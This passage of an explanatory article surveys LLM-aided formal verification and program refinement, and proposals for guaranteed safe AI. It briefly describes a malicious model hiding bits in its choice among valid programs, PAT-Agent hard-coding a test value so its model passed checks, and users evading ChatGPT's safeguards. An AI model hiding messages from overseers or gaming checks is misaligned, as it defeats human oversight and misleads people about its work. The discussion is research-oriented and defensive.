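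This guarantee depends on a sound prover. Lean, a widely used proof checker, has had a soundness bug, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises running tests before trusting AI-written Lean code. The guarantee also fails if the model can change the specification or add assumptions, because a false assumption can make a wrong program provable.

More precise feedback can reduce the number of attempts. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), the model must write an argument in numbered steps that a failed obligation holds. The method then formally checks individual steps and reports the faulty ones, but does not verify how the argument splits into cases.

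### Refine4LLM

Cai, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Large Language Model Aided Program Refinement*, connected GPT-4 to Morgan's laws in a tool called LLM4PR. They first trained the model further on examples from Morgan's textbook. At each step GPT-4 picks a law and supplies the creative part, and the tool does the rest:

| Law | GPT-4 supplies | The tool then |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Nothing | Proves that the precondition implies the postcondition |
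| Sequential composition | A middle condition | Writes the two smaller specifications |
| Assignment | An expression | Proves the side condition |
| Alternation | A guard | Writes a specification for each branch |
| Iteration | A guard | Writes specifications for the initialisation and the loop body |

The paper's main example is computing the square root of a real number N to within an error e. On its own, GPT-4 wrote a search that used N as the upper bound, which is wrong for N = 0.25 because the root, 0.5, is larger than N. In the derivation, the first assignment has to establish x² ≤ N < y², so the prover would reject y := N. GPT-4 chose y := N + 1, the same bound as in the integer derivation.

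Cai and colleagues tested the tool on HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, 157 of which they could specify formally. EvalPlus has the same problems with over 80 times as many tests:

| Method | Problems | Passed HumanEval tests | Passed EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the English description | 164 | 145 | 128 |
| GPT-4 with English and a formal specification | 157 | 148 | 142 |
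| LLM4PR with a formal specification | 157 | 150 | 150 |

The extra tests exposed no further faults in the derived programs. However, most of the improvement came from the formal specification, which raised GPT-4's pass rate on EvalPlus from 78% to 90%, though on a slightly different set of problems. Refinement then raised it to 96%.

LLM4PR also accepts loops without a termination proof and counts the result as partially correct. A loop that never ends can satisfy every other obligation, as the square root derivation showed. For loops on floating-point numbers, one of the tool's laws inserts a check that stops the program if the variant has not changed. The program then ends without an answer instead of looping forever.

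In *Automated program refinement* (2025), Cai, Hou and colleagues developed the approach into Refine4LLM, which can also learn new refinement laws. They report that it produced more robust code than existing tools and shortened refinement and verification. According to the tool's page, *Refine4LLM*, the experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, so their pass rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (2024), a research roadmap, presents the same loop of proposing and proving steps as a way to bring refinement to larger programs.

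### Deriving hardware

Circuits need different laws because they run indefinitely and all their registers change together at each tick of a clock. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, Li, Mandell and Pan (2026) devised 26 core laws for circuits. RTL, or register-transfer level, is the usual way to describe a circuit, by its registers and the logic that calculates their next values. Their specification statement, w:[pre, dur, post], requires dur to hold throughout execution and can also include assumptions about the environment.

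Their system gives the model a narrower task than LLM4PR does. The model answers specific questions, such as how to split a case or what value a register should take next, and the engine selects the matching law. The engine also applies every step that needs no choice. Dafny, the verifier used for IronFleet, checks the proof obligations.

The running example is Euclid's algorithm. Registers a and b start with two positive numbers, and the contract requires their greatest common divisor to stay the same. The derivation goes as follows:

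1. **Iteration.** The model proposes an invariant that combines the initial conditions with the requirement on the divisor. Dafny proves that it holds at the start and implies dur. The remaining task is to specify one clock tick that preserves it.
2. **Alternation.** The model proposes the cases a > b, a < b and a = b, and Dafny proves that they cover everything.
3. **Strengthen postcondition.** For the first case, the model proposes that a + b must decrease.
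4. **Assignment.** The model proposes a − b as the next value of a. Dafny proves that this preserves the invariant and lowers the sum.

The second case is similar, and in the third the registers already hold the answer. The finished circuit therefore replaces the larger number with the difference between the two at each tick, and leaves both registers unchanged once they are equal.

The third step is necessary because Li and colleagues left progress out of the contract to keep the example short. A circuit that never changed its registers would satisfy the contract as written.

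They also describe a failed step, in which the model requires a + b to decrease before it has split the cases. This is impossible if both registers hold 6, because two positive numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 add up to at least 12. Dafny finds a counterexample of this kind, and the engine goes back and prompts the model to split the cases first.

Li and colleagues tried the system on three benchmarks with two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. They checked the benchmarks and found 26 defective problems, leaving 210 sound ones. In each cell below, the first figure is for Flash and the second is for Argon. MAGE is a multi-agent system that writes its own tests and uses them to debug its designs. Tokens are the pieces of text that the models process.

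| Method | Sound problems passed (of 210) | Defective problems passed (of 26) | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 198 / 200 | 6 / 11 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| MAGE | 203 / 202 | 7 / 11 | 7.9 / 4.4 |
| Stepwise refinement | 202 / 201 | 2 / 7 | 4.8 / 2.6 |

Refinement passed the tests on about as many of the sound problems as plain generation did, but used 6 to 13 times as many tokens. The tests cannot measure refinement's main benefit, a proof that the design meets its contract. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 44.2% of the model-written designs that passed every test in one of these benchmarks failed formal verification. Plain generation may also have benefited from benchmark solutions in the models' training data.

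In nine of the defective problems, the tests contradict the written requirements, so a design can pass only by violating the requirements. Refinement passed none of these nine, which is a good sign, because the proof is meant to make the design follow its contract, whether or not the contract is what the customer wanted. When Li and colleagues rewrote the requirements to match the tests, refinement passed six of the nine with each model.

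Another eight problems are ambiguous. The researchers revealed the ambiguity by asking for five different designs for each problem, at least two of which behaved differently from each other. In the remaining nine, the tests are faulty, and some reject the reference design. Deriving several designs does not readily expose this kind of defect.

The system had eleven composed laws, each of which packages a common sequence of core laws. With Argon, it solved 224 single-clock problems with or without the composed laws, but without them it needed 2.1 times as many steps and 5.1 times as much Dafny time. Morgan and colleagues had expected human developers to build up such laws with experience. Using a composed law doesn't require trusting anything new, because its proof uses only the core laws.

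### Event-B Agent

In *Event-B Agent*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the larger task of writing complete Event-B models from English requirements. Their system, which uses GPT-5, first plans which requirements to introduce at each refinement and proposes gluing invariants in English. At each level, it then writes the formal model, looks for counterexamples with ProB and attempts the proofs. When a proof fails, GPT-5 selects a repair from a fixed list, such as strengthening a guard or an invariant. The system replays all the proofs whenever the Event-B model changes.

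In one example, the program must find the index j at which a function f has its smallest value. The abstract model requires only that the final j is correct. The refinement adds a scanning index i, with the gluing invariant that, during the search, f(j) is the smallest of the first i values. PAT-Agent, the strongest of the three comparison systems, relied on model checking while building its model. The model passed the check but worked only if the smallest value was 3, because PAT-Agent had hard-coded a test value.

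On 27 systems, Event-B Agent discharged 97.86% of the obligations. It fulfilled 93.79% of the requirements, compared with 75.78% for PAT-Agent. A requirement counts as fulfilled if the model expresses it and the provers discharge the related obligations.

This is a large improvement, but it falls short of correctness by construction. The paper defines a model as correct by construction only if it covers every requirement and the provers discharge every obligation. The systems averaged 182 obligations, of which roughly four or five remained unproved on average. The discharge rate was lower for refinement obligations, at 92.56% overall and 82.13% for the nine most complex systems. An unproved obligation may be true but too hard for the provers, but until somebody proves it, nobody knows whether the detailed model keeps the properties of the abstract one. The 93.79% figure is also based on the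 assumption that a requirement fulfilled at one level stays fulfilled at later ones, which depends on the same refinement obligations.

To find out what refinement contributed, Wang and colleagues removed it and also removed the guidance on choosing repairs. These are the percentages of requirements fulfilled, with nine systems in each of the first three columns:

| Version | Simple | Medium | Complex | All |
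|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.3 | 83.2 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Refinement only | 83.0 | 85.4 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Repair guidance only | 95.8 | 88.6 | 75.5 | 86.7 |
| Both | 94.2 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.8 |

With repair guidance, adding refinement made little difference for simple systems but raised the result for complex ones by 18 points. Refinement helped complex systems much less without guidance, and even that small gain is doubtful because the provers discharged only 46.53% of the refinement obligations for those systems. Refinement seems to be worth its extra obligations when a system is complex and the tool can prove most of them.

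Event-B Agent also weakens the usual guarantee about bad proposals, because some of its repairs add axioms. If a proof needs a fact about the constants, GPT-5 may add it as an axiom without proof. CLEARSY's engineers took a similar risk when they added rules to Atelier B, but they had to prove each rule. ProB checks that the axioms are consistent, but they can still be false of the real system.

### Proof sketches

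Strengthening a guard can also discharge an obligation for the wrong reason. Event-B Agent produced the sorting model described earlier, which could move the smallest remaining element into place only if it was already there. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem in September 2026 with ProGS, a method that begins with a proof sketch. The sketch is a tree in which each branching point is a case split and each leaf is an event.

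A prover checks that the guards at each branching point cover every case of the guard above them, which is the side condition of the alternation law. These checks replace the single large obligation for deadlock freedom with many small ones. If every event below a branching point fails to preserve the same invariant, the language model repairs that whole part of the tree. For the sorting model, ProGS split the faulty event into four cases. One moves the element if it is larger than the last sorted one, and others cover the end of the sort and the states where that comparison fails.

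The comparison used the same 27 systems, with GPT-5.4 mini for every method. Conformance measures how well a model reproduces sample runs of a correct reference model. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Obligations discharged | Requirements fulfilled | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, without proof feedback | 95.2 | 77.8 | 62.9 |
| Event-B Agent | 95.6 | 94.1 | 48.7 |
| ProGS without structural checks | 98.2 | 96.2 | 60.0 |
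| ProGS | 96.7 | 90.3 | 69.7 |

Event-B Agent fulfilled far more requirements than the basic agent but reproduced the correct behaviour less often. Removing the structural checks from ProGS also improved the two proof scores but lowered conformance. The proportion of discharged obligations is therefore a bad target for a system that can change its own model. Conformance is also an imperfect measure, because it was tested with only three cases per system, but it detects models that satisfy their invariants by doing too little.

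ProGS also made fewer requests to the language model for each failed obligation it resolved, 2.4 compared with 7.1 for Event-B Agent. Even so, 38 of its 120 initially unproved obligations stayed unproved.

### Cheap proofs of finished code

Language models have also made post-hoc verification much less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal methods company Theorem. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing).

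A fuzz test runs a library on each input and checks for crashes. The project turned these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that no input below a size limit causes a crash. The proofs cover 239 entry points and also rule out memory errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) writes that such proofs used to be rare because they were expensive.

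OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library.

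Like the run-time error proofs for iFACTS, most of these proofs aim to show that the program doesn't crash, not that its answers are correct. One exception is Claude's proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code meets its published standard. The general guarantee applies only to inputs under 64 megabytes, to code reached from the chosen entry points, and to programs compiled for RISC-V processors in a modelled Linux environment. Because the proofs are about compiled code, users don't have to trust the compiler, but a version compiled for another processor would need its own proof.

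GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) applies post-hoc proof to new code written by AI agents. The prototype, developed with Microsoft Research, first asks the team what the software should do and records the answers, which two reviewers must approve. The kit then turns what it can of this record into a formal specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust. An agent writes the code, and Verus checks it against the specification for every possible input. Tests cover what Verus cannot reach, such as an outside cryptography library, and the kit labels each result as proved or tested.

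### Is stepwise derivation still worth its cost?

For existing code the question hardly arises. Nobody is going to derive 123 libraries again, and post-hoc proof works on them as they are.

For new code, the traditional argument for refinement is that small steps need smaller proofs. Proof size matters less when a machine writes the proofs, although Event-B Agent's results on complex systems suggest that it still affects whether automatic tools succeed. Neither LLM4PR's experiments nor the hardware study included the most relevant comparison, in which the same model writes a whole program from the same formal specification and then proves it. Their baselines only had to pass tests, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from refinement and how much from having a specification and a prover.

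The case for local feedback is stronger. A failed refinement step identifies the decision that caused the problem, while a failed test shows only that the circuit is wrong somewhere. ProGS also needed fewer requests, which suggests that feedback about the right part of a model saves work, although a post-hoc verifier can provide some of that feedback by reporting which assertion failed.

Traceability is the benefit of refinement that post-hoc proof is least likely to replace. Li and colleagues' system records which requirement, decision and law produced each line of the circuit description. An engineer changing a requirement can use these records to find the affected lines, whereas a person can learn little from 600,000 lines of machine-written proof. Li and colleagues did not test whether the records help engineers find faults or make changes faster, so their practical value is still uncertain.

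Maintenance also depends on whether proofs still work after a program changes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) takes 334 valid Lean proofs written by language models and rechecks them, unaltered, after changes to the program's structure. In one case, moving code into a helper function broke the benchmark's reference proof but not a small model's proof, so machine-written proofs are not always more fragile. If a model can quickly write a new proof after each change, keeping the old derivation saves less work.

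Stepwise derivation is most attractive where people must review the design decisions, such as those for a railway controller or a chip that is expensive to remanufacture. For ordinary software, writing the code and then proving it correct will probably take less work.

### From English to a specification

Both approaches need a correct specification, and language models increasingly write the first draft. In the 2024 study by Cai and colleagues, GPT-4 formalised 115 of the 157 HumanEval problems correctly. People checked the whole set and corrected the other 42 before the experiment. Without that check, the tool could have derived programs that were proved correct against a wrong specification. The newer models described earlier also had trouble writing correct TLA+.

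A weak specification is harder to notice than a wrong one because the proof succeeds easily. GitHub Next uses the term "vibe verification" for proofs of properties that rule out almost nothing. Its example requirement is that only admin accounts get admin tokens. If the formal version required only that the function return either a token or an error, Verus would accept a program that gave admin tokens to everyone. The two reviewers approve a plain-language record of the intent, so they can catch a misunderstanding of what the team wants, but they may miss an error in the translation from that record to the formula.

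Li and colleagues check the formal contract itself. Their system first rejects clauses that no circuit can implement. Dafny then checks that the contract is consistent, constrains every output and register, and agrees with any tables or diagrams in the requirements. Finally, a language model translates the contract back into English and compares the translation with the original requirements. The model may repeat an earlier misreading of the requirements, so engineers can still review and correct the contract. Each clause refers to the requirement it expresses, which makes the review easier.

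Event-B Agent has weaker protection because it assumes that the requirements are consistent and measures coverage using labels that the language model attaches to its own invariants and events.

The library project largely avoided translating from English by starting from fuzz tests, which programmers had already written and used for years. This is a good approach where such tests exist, but the proof covers only what they check. For a new design, deriving several versions can expose gaps in the requirements before anybody chooses a version. For example, if the requirements say that a counter should "count to 10", some versions may stop at 9 and others at 10, and the engineer can ask the customer which is right.

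## Can AI systems be built this way?

Developers train language models rather than deriving them, although a language model can help to derive a train controller. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on examples. The smaller networks that recognise obstacles or steer cars are trained the same way.

Refinement needs a specification, an order that determines when one description may replace another, laws for carrying out each refinement step, and monotone composition, which lets developers refine parts separately. Training a neural network has no real equivalent of any of these, but a trained network can still be part of a system that engineers develop by refinement.

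### Training compared with refinement

A full specification for a network that finds pedestrians in camera images would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to do. Developers label example images instead, but even a billion labels would cover almost none of the 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

Some learned components have a specification. *No Trust without regulation!* (2023) points out that a simulator can serve as the specification if it already defines the behaviour a network should learn. Where no specification exists, engineers can still check that a network f is robust, which means that small changes to an input x do not change the output: f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within some distance ε of x. This property is weak, because even a network that labels every image "empty road" satisfies it.

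The refinement order applies to neural networks, but it isn't much use there. A classifier gives one answer for each input and always stops. If it answers "pedestrian" for some image, it guarantees the postcondition "the answer is pedestrian", and any refinement must guarantee this too. The only refinements of a classifier are therefore programs that give the same answer as it does on every input, so a training step that corrects a mistake is not a refinement. Developers compare networks by their average scores instead. For example, a new version that corrects eight errors and makes three new ones might raise the score from 990 images out of 1,000 to 995, but it may miss a pedestrian whom the old version found.

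The usual training step is w := w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L measures the error on some examples and η is the learning rate. The step reduces the error slightly if η is small enough. The assignment law would require a proof that the new weights satisfy a postcondition, but training includes no such proof, so engineers who verify networks mostly do so after training. Tools such as Marabou take the finished weights and a property, and search for a proof or a counterexample. Developers can add the counterexample to the training data, but the retrained network may violate the property on other inputs.

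Composition also fails for trained networks, because their layers have no separate specifications. In a refinement, each part has its own specification, and the surrounding code relies only on that. Suppose the first layer of a network should pass on x but has learned x + 1, and the second layer has learned to subtract 1. The network's output is correct, but if a developer repairs the first layer, every answer becomes too low by 1.

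### A proved controller around a learned component

Engineers can avoid these problems by proving a safety property that does not depend on what the network has learned. The ABZ conferences, which also set the landing gear and Hybrid Level 3 problems, used highway driving as their 2025 case study. The task was to model a safety controller for a learned agent that drives in a simulator, repeatedly choosing to speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right.

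The heart of such a controller is a small refinement. Let Safe be the set of actions that are safe in the current state, and let net be the agent's choice. The specification a:[true, a ∈ Safe] becomes

```
if net ∈ Safe → a := net
[] net ∉ Safe → a := brake
fi
```

One of the guards always holds. The first assignment is correct because of its guard, and the second is correct if braking is always safe. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so it stays valid when developers retrain the agent.

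The hard part is defining Safe. A well-known rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, calculates the gap that a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes that the car behind accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the car in front brakes at B at most. If their speeds are v and u, the safe gap is

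vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B.

With speeds of 30 and 25 metres per second, a reaction time of one second, and a, b and B of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is about 94 metres. If worn brakes reduce b from 5 to 3, the car needs about 163 metres, and a proof that assumed 5 no longer applies. A third car that suddenly cuts in can leave no safe action. The modeller must then assume that drivers don't do this, or guarantee only that the controlled car will not cause a collision.

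In 2024, Fabian Vu, Jannik Dunkelau and Michael Leuschel connected a trained highway agent to a B model of a safety controller. They ran the two together in ProB and assessed them by replaying journeys and collecting statistics from simulations. These statistics measure how well the combination works in the simulator, but do not prove that it never crashes.

Obstacle detection on trains is a harder case. Jan Gruteser and colleagues (2023) wrote a B model of a shunting locomotive that uses a trained network to detect obstacles. They used model checking to establish that the system was safe under certain assumptions, and simulation to estimate how likely errors were when the network made mistakes. The highway controller could overrule the agent because it had the other cars' positions. The locomotive's controller depends on the network for that information, so it receives no signal to brake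 if the network misses a wagon.

A second sensor helps if it fails independently of the first. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if two independent components each fail at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n². If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both would miss one in a million. But fog can make both miss obstacles, and the proof of the controller cannot show how often that happens.

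### Compiling a network as refinement

A trained network can serve as the specification. It is a precise list of multiplications, additions and simple functions, which a compiler must turn into fast code. *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* follows a matrix multiplication through MLIR, a framework for building such compilers. The initial program does not fix the order of the additions or the layout of memory. One step divides the calculation into small blocks, and another assigns memory to the data. Each step settles a different choice, so engineers can consider them separately and combine the results by the transitivity of refinement.

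Rounding makes some of these steps incorrect. Between 16 and 32, some 8-bit number formats used in AI can represent only even numbers. In such a format, 16 + 1 rounds to 16, so (16 + 1) + 1 gives 16, while 16 + (1 + 1) gives 18. If a later layer tests whether the sum exceeds 17, the order of addition can change the network's answer. The specification must either fix the order or explicitly allow any order. If it allows any order, more compilers satisfy it, but it guarantees less about the output.

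MLIR compilers are in industrial use, but they do not prove their steps. The obligations exist only as C++ code and tests. A new project called Keystone aims to change this. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes it as a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to build verified software for serving language models. The plan includes proving that fast code for running a model refines the mathematical function the model defines.

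Donaldson spent years trying to make formal methods scale before turning to randomised testing. He cites a study of seL4 and other large developments in which proof size grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. He now thinks language models may make such proofs practical, but Keystone has only just begun.

Even a perfect result would show only that the deployed code computes what the trained network computes. If the network fails to detect pedestrians at dusk, the deployed code will also fail to detect them.

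### Guarantees built into the architecture

Developers can also choose a network's structure so that every possible setting of its weights has a certain property. Suppose a network decides how hard to brake, and must never brake less hard because the car is closing on an obstacle faster. If x is the closing speed, the network could be

f(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁x + b₁) + ... + uₙ max(0, wₙx + bₙ),

where every u and w is at least zero. As x rises, no term can fall, so f(x) cannot fall either. Training may adjust the numbers freely within these limits, and the property holds at every stage.

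This combines training with refinement. The architecture acts as a nondeterministic specification that permits many functions, the developer proves the property for all of them, and training picks one by its score on examples. The proof extends to deeper networks of this kind because composing non-decreasing functions gives another non-decreasing function.

The guarantee is narrow, though. If training sets every w to zero, the car brakes equally hard at every speed and the property still holds. The formula also rules out some good behaviour. The slope of f can only increase with x, so braking cannot level off at high speeds as it does in a real car. In this case, capping the output at the maximum braking force fixes the problem and preserves the property. In general, a developer has to check that the restricted network can still perform its task.

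Klas Leino and colleagues (2022) devised a correction layer that works with any classifier and enforces rules about how it may rank its answers for certain inputs. For a collision warning system, a rule might forbid ranking "turn left" first when another aircraft is close on the left. If the classifier breaks a rule, the layer reorders the answers, preserving the classifier's accuracy whenever the rules allow. The layer added less than a millisecond even for large networks. However, its rules must refer to inputs that the program can measure. A rule could apply when another aircraft is within a kilometre, if distance is an input, but not when there is a child in the picture.

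### Having AI write a proved program

An AI system can write a control program instead of controlling something directly. For example, it can write a program that routes trains, together with a proof that the program never sends two trains into the same block. Once a checker has accepted the proof, the model has no further part in running the railway and is not in the trusted base.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions directed a fleet of AI agents to build a verified stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier verified stacks had taken expert teams years. The layers are verified to different degrees. The person was also a formal methods specialist, so the result may not carry over to ordinary teams.

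A malicious model might still use the freedom that a specification leaves to pass hidden information, perhaps to another AI system. If 1,024 different programs satisfy the specification, the choice among them can carry ten bits. One proposal is to accept an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one, so that the model can only give that answer or decline. This could work for a question such as "how long is the shortest route?". It is much harder for programs, because there is almost always another way to write them.

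The approach also requires a task that somebody can specify. Developers can prove that a program keeps trains apart, but to prove that a program recognises pedestrians, they would first have to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

### Proposals for whole systems

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry suggest specifying the whole system first. For automatic emergency braking, engineers would specify that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object, then work out what the neural network that processes camera images must contribute. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, for example, a network that misses a pedestrian at 80 metres but reliably detects them at 50 is good enough. This makes the network's specification smaller, but engineers still have to establish that the network meets it. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry consider trustworthy-by-construction design promising but in its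 infancy, because it depends on better ways to specify and verify learned components.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 for provably safe systems, in which proofs control access to anything dangerous. Under their proposal, a powerful AI system could reason in any way, but a simple gatekeeper would let it act only if it supplied a valid proof that the action met a specification. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. The proof would cover the machine, while biosafety experts would decide what belongs on the list. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro responds to the objection that no algorithm can verify every program by saying that engineers should design systems they can verify.

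Dalrymple and colleagues count both programmes among the central examples of what they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

| Component | Purpose | Example for a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system affects its surroundings | Each step takes the robot one metre towards its charger with probability 2/3, and towards a staircase with probability 1/3 |
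| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The robot reaches the staircase with probability at most 1% |
| Verifier | Produces a guarantee that others can check | The function V below |

Put the charger at position 0 and the staircase at 10, start the robot at 3, and let it stop at either end. Define V(x) = 2ˣ⁻¹⁰. This is never negative, and it equals 1 at the staircase. Its expected value after a step is

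⅓V(x + 1) + ⅔V(x − 1) = ⅔V(x) + ⅓V(x) = V(x).

On average, then, V stays at its starting value. Since V is 1 at the staircase and positive elsewhere, the chance of ending at the staircase is at most V(3), which is 1/128, or about 0.8%. The robot therefore meets the specification.

V serves as an invariant. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such functions for systems where people could not write them by hand. A small, trusted checker would then test each one. The refinement tools built around language models divide the work in the same way.

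The result is only as accurate as the world model. If the robot actually steps towards the staircase with probability 0.4, its risk of reaching it is about 4%. Event-B proofs also depend on their models of the environment, but the numbers make the dependence easier to see here.

Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees than a proof, including a bound on the probability of harm or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computation. The word "guaranteed" therefore covers a wide range, and an estimate that has not yet converged may be of very little use to an operator.

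Dalrymple and colleagues' main argument for the approach is that testing cannot rule out rare or deliberate failures. They cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also say that a car which drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. This overstates what the test shows, because a car that fails at random, once per million miles on average, has a 37% chance of passing it. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million miles, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure, under conditions like those it will meet in use.

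### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anybody can write the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, and suggest defining harm for each context or using several specifications at once. Supporters add that people can often specify unacceptable states without defining all human values. On an electricity grid, for instance, engineers already know the safe range of voltages. This is a good reply for grids, but it doesn't apply to conversation. Some supporters accept that natural language is too open to define safety formally, and don't recommend the approach for chatbots.

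In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson compares guaranteed safe AI with the models engineers use to calculate the forces on a bridge. He argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond such models, because its supporters add a formal safety specification and hope to get very strong guarantees from it.

World models raise a related problem, especially if they must include people. Supporters reply that a model doesn't have to be exact, only conservative. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. This is logically sound, but a conservative model can easily be useless. If a traffic model allows other drivers to do anything physically possible, a crash is always possible, so no car would be allowed to drive. Assuming that drivers behave reasonably makes the model useful again, but that assumption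 needs evidence.

A proposal for screening viruses shows the same trade-off. A checker would compare each protein that a virus produces with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This avoids simulating the whole human body, but supporters admit that it would reject some useful gene therapies. The proof would also depend on the claim that a virus cannot do harm in any other way, which biologists would have to assess.

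Supporters have a better answer to the worry that requiring proofs would make AI systems too limited to compete. An advanced controller may take any action, without a proof that its whole plan is safe, as long as a simple backup controller can still bring the system to safety from the next state. On the highway, for example, the agent may make any maneuver that leaves enough room to brake. The verifier then has to check only a step or two ahead. This works where a safe fallback exists, such as braking, but it is less clear what the fallback would be for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company's accounts.

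Some supporters also want monitors that compare the world model with reality and switch to the backup if the two disagree. Every proof in this field depends on assumptions, so it is sensible to check them during operation, and one critic was unfair to object that nobody who believed in the guarantee would need a monitor. The critic's other complaint, that there was no demonstration, was more serious. Supporters replied in early 2025 that the framework was less than a year old, but that reply has become weaker with time.

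### Which systems the claims concern

The evidence is strongest for the ordinary software around an AI model. Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes similar work for data centres. Verified hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, and verified network controls could limit where information flows, and verified logging could guarantee that audit records are complete. Such software can restrict an AI agent's access even if nobody can predict what the agent will try.

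In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal methods researchers. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The question concerns servers, compilers and networks, so a favourable answer would not mean that researchers expect to prove a language model harmless.

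Engineers can prove properties of a narrow learned component when they can describe its inputs and surroundings mathematically, as with the braking network or a controller for a known machine. Proofs about perception remain difficult because the specification has to refer to things that only the network can recognise.

The boldest claims are about general-purpose models. The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, describes methods for certifying properties of chatbots and AI agents, such as whether they write secure code or cause catastrophic risks in conversation. According to the abstract, these certificates generalise better than benchmarks or red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. That would be valuable, but a certificate covers only the conversations and harms in its specification. Certification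 is a better way to measure a finished model, but it does not make training a series of proved steps.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest test of these ideas. When it began in 2024, under Dalrymple, it aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

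The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that specialised ones were no longer worth developing to use the programme's tools. ARIA cancelled the machine learning part and moved its £18 million into the tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, mainly by using AI agents to model and verify important systems.

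The ARIA programme's first priority is cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's total funding at £59 million and lists a rolling call for cybersecurity proposals. Several theory projects have closed, while others continue, including work on certificates for random processes and on a logic for verified machine learning. Physical systems remain a longer-term goal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of these chains, and is now testing applications with industrial partners.

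The change has shifted the programme's focus from controlling powerful AI systems to verifying what they produce, which is much closer to what B and SPARK engineers have always done. It does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible, since neither of ARIA's reasons was a failed proof. The programme ends in late 2027. The plan does not require anyone to trust AI agents blindly, but how much they can help depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. According to Ammann, the programme is still considering whether to assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030.
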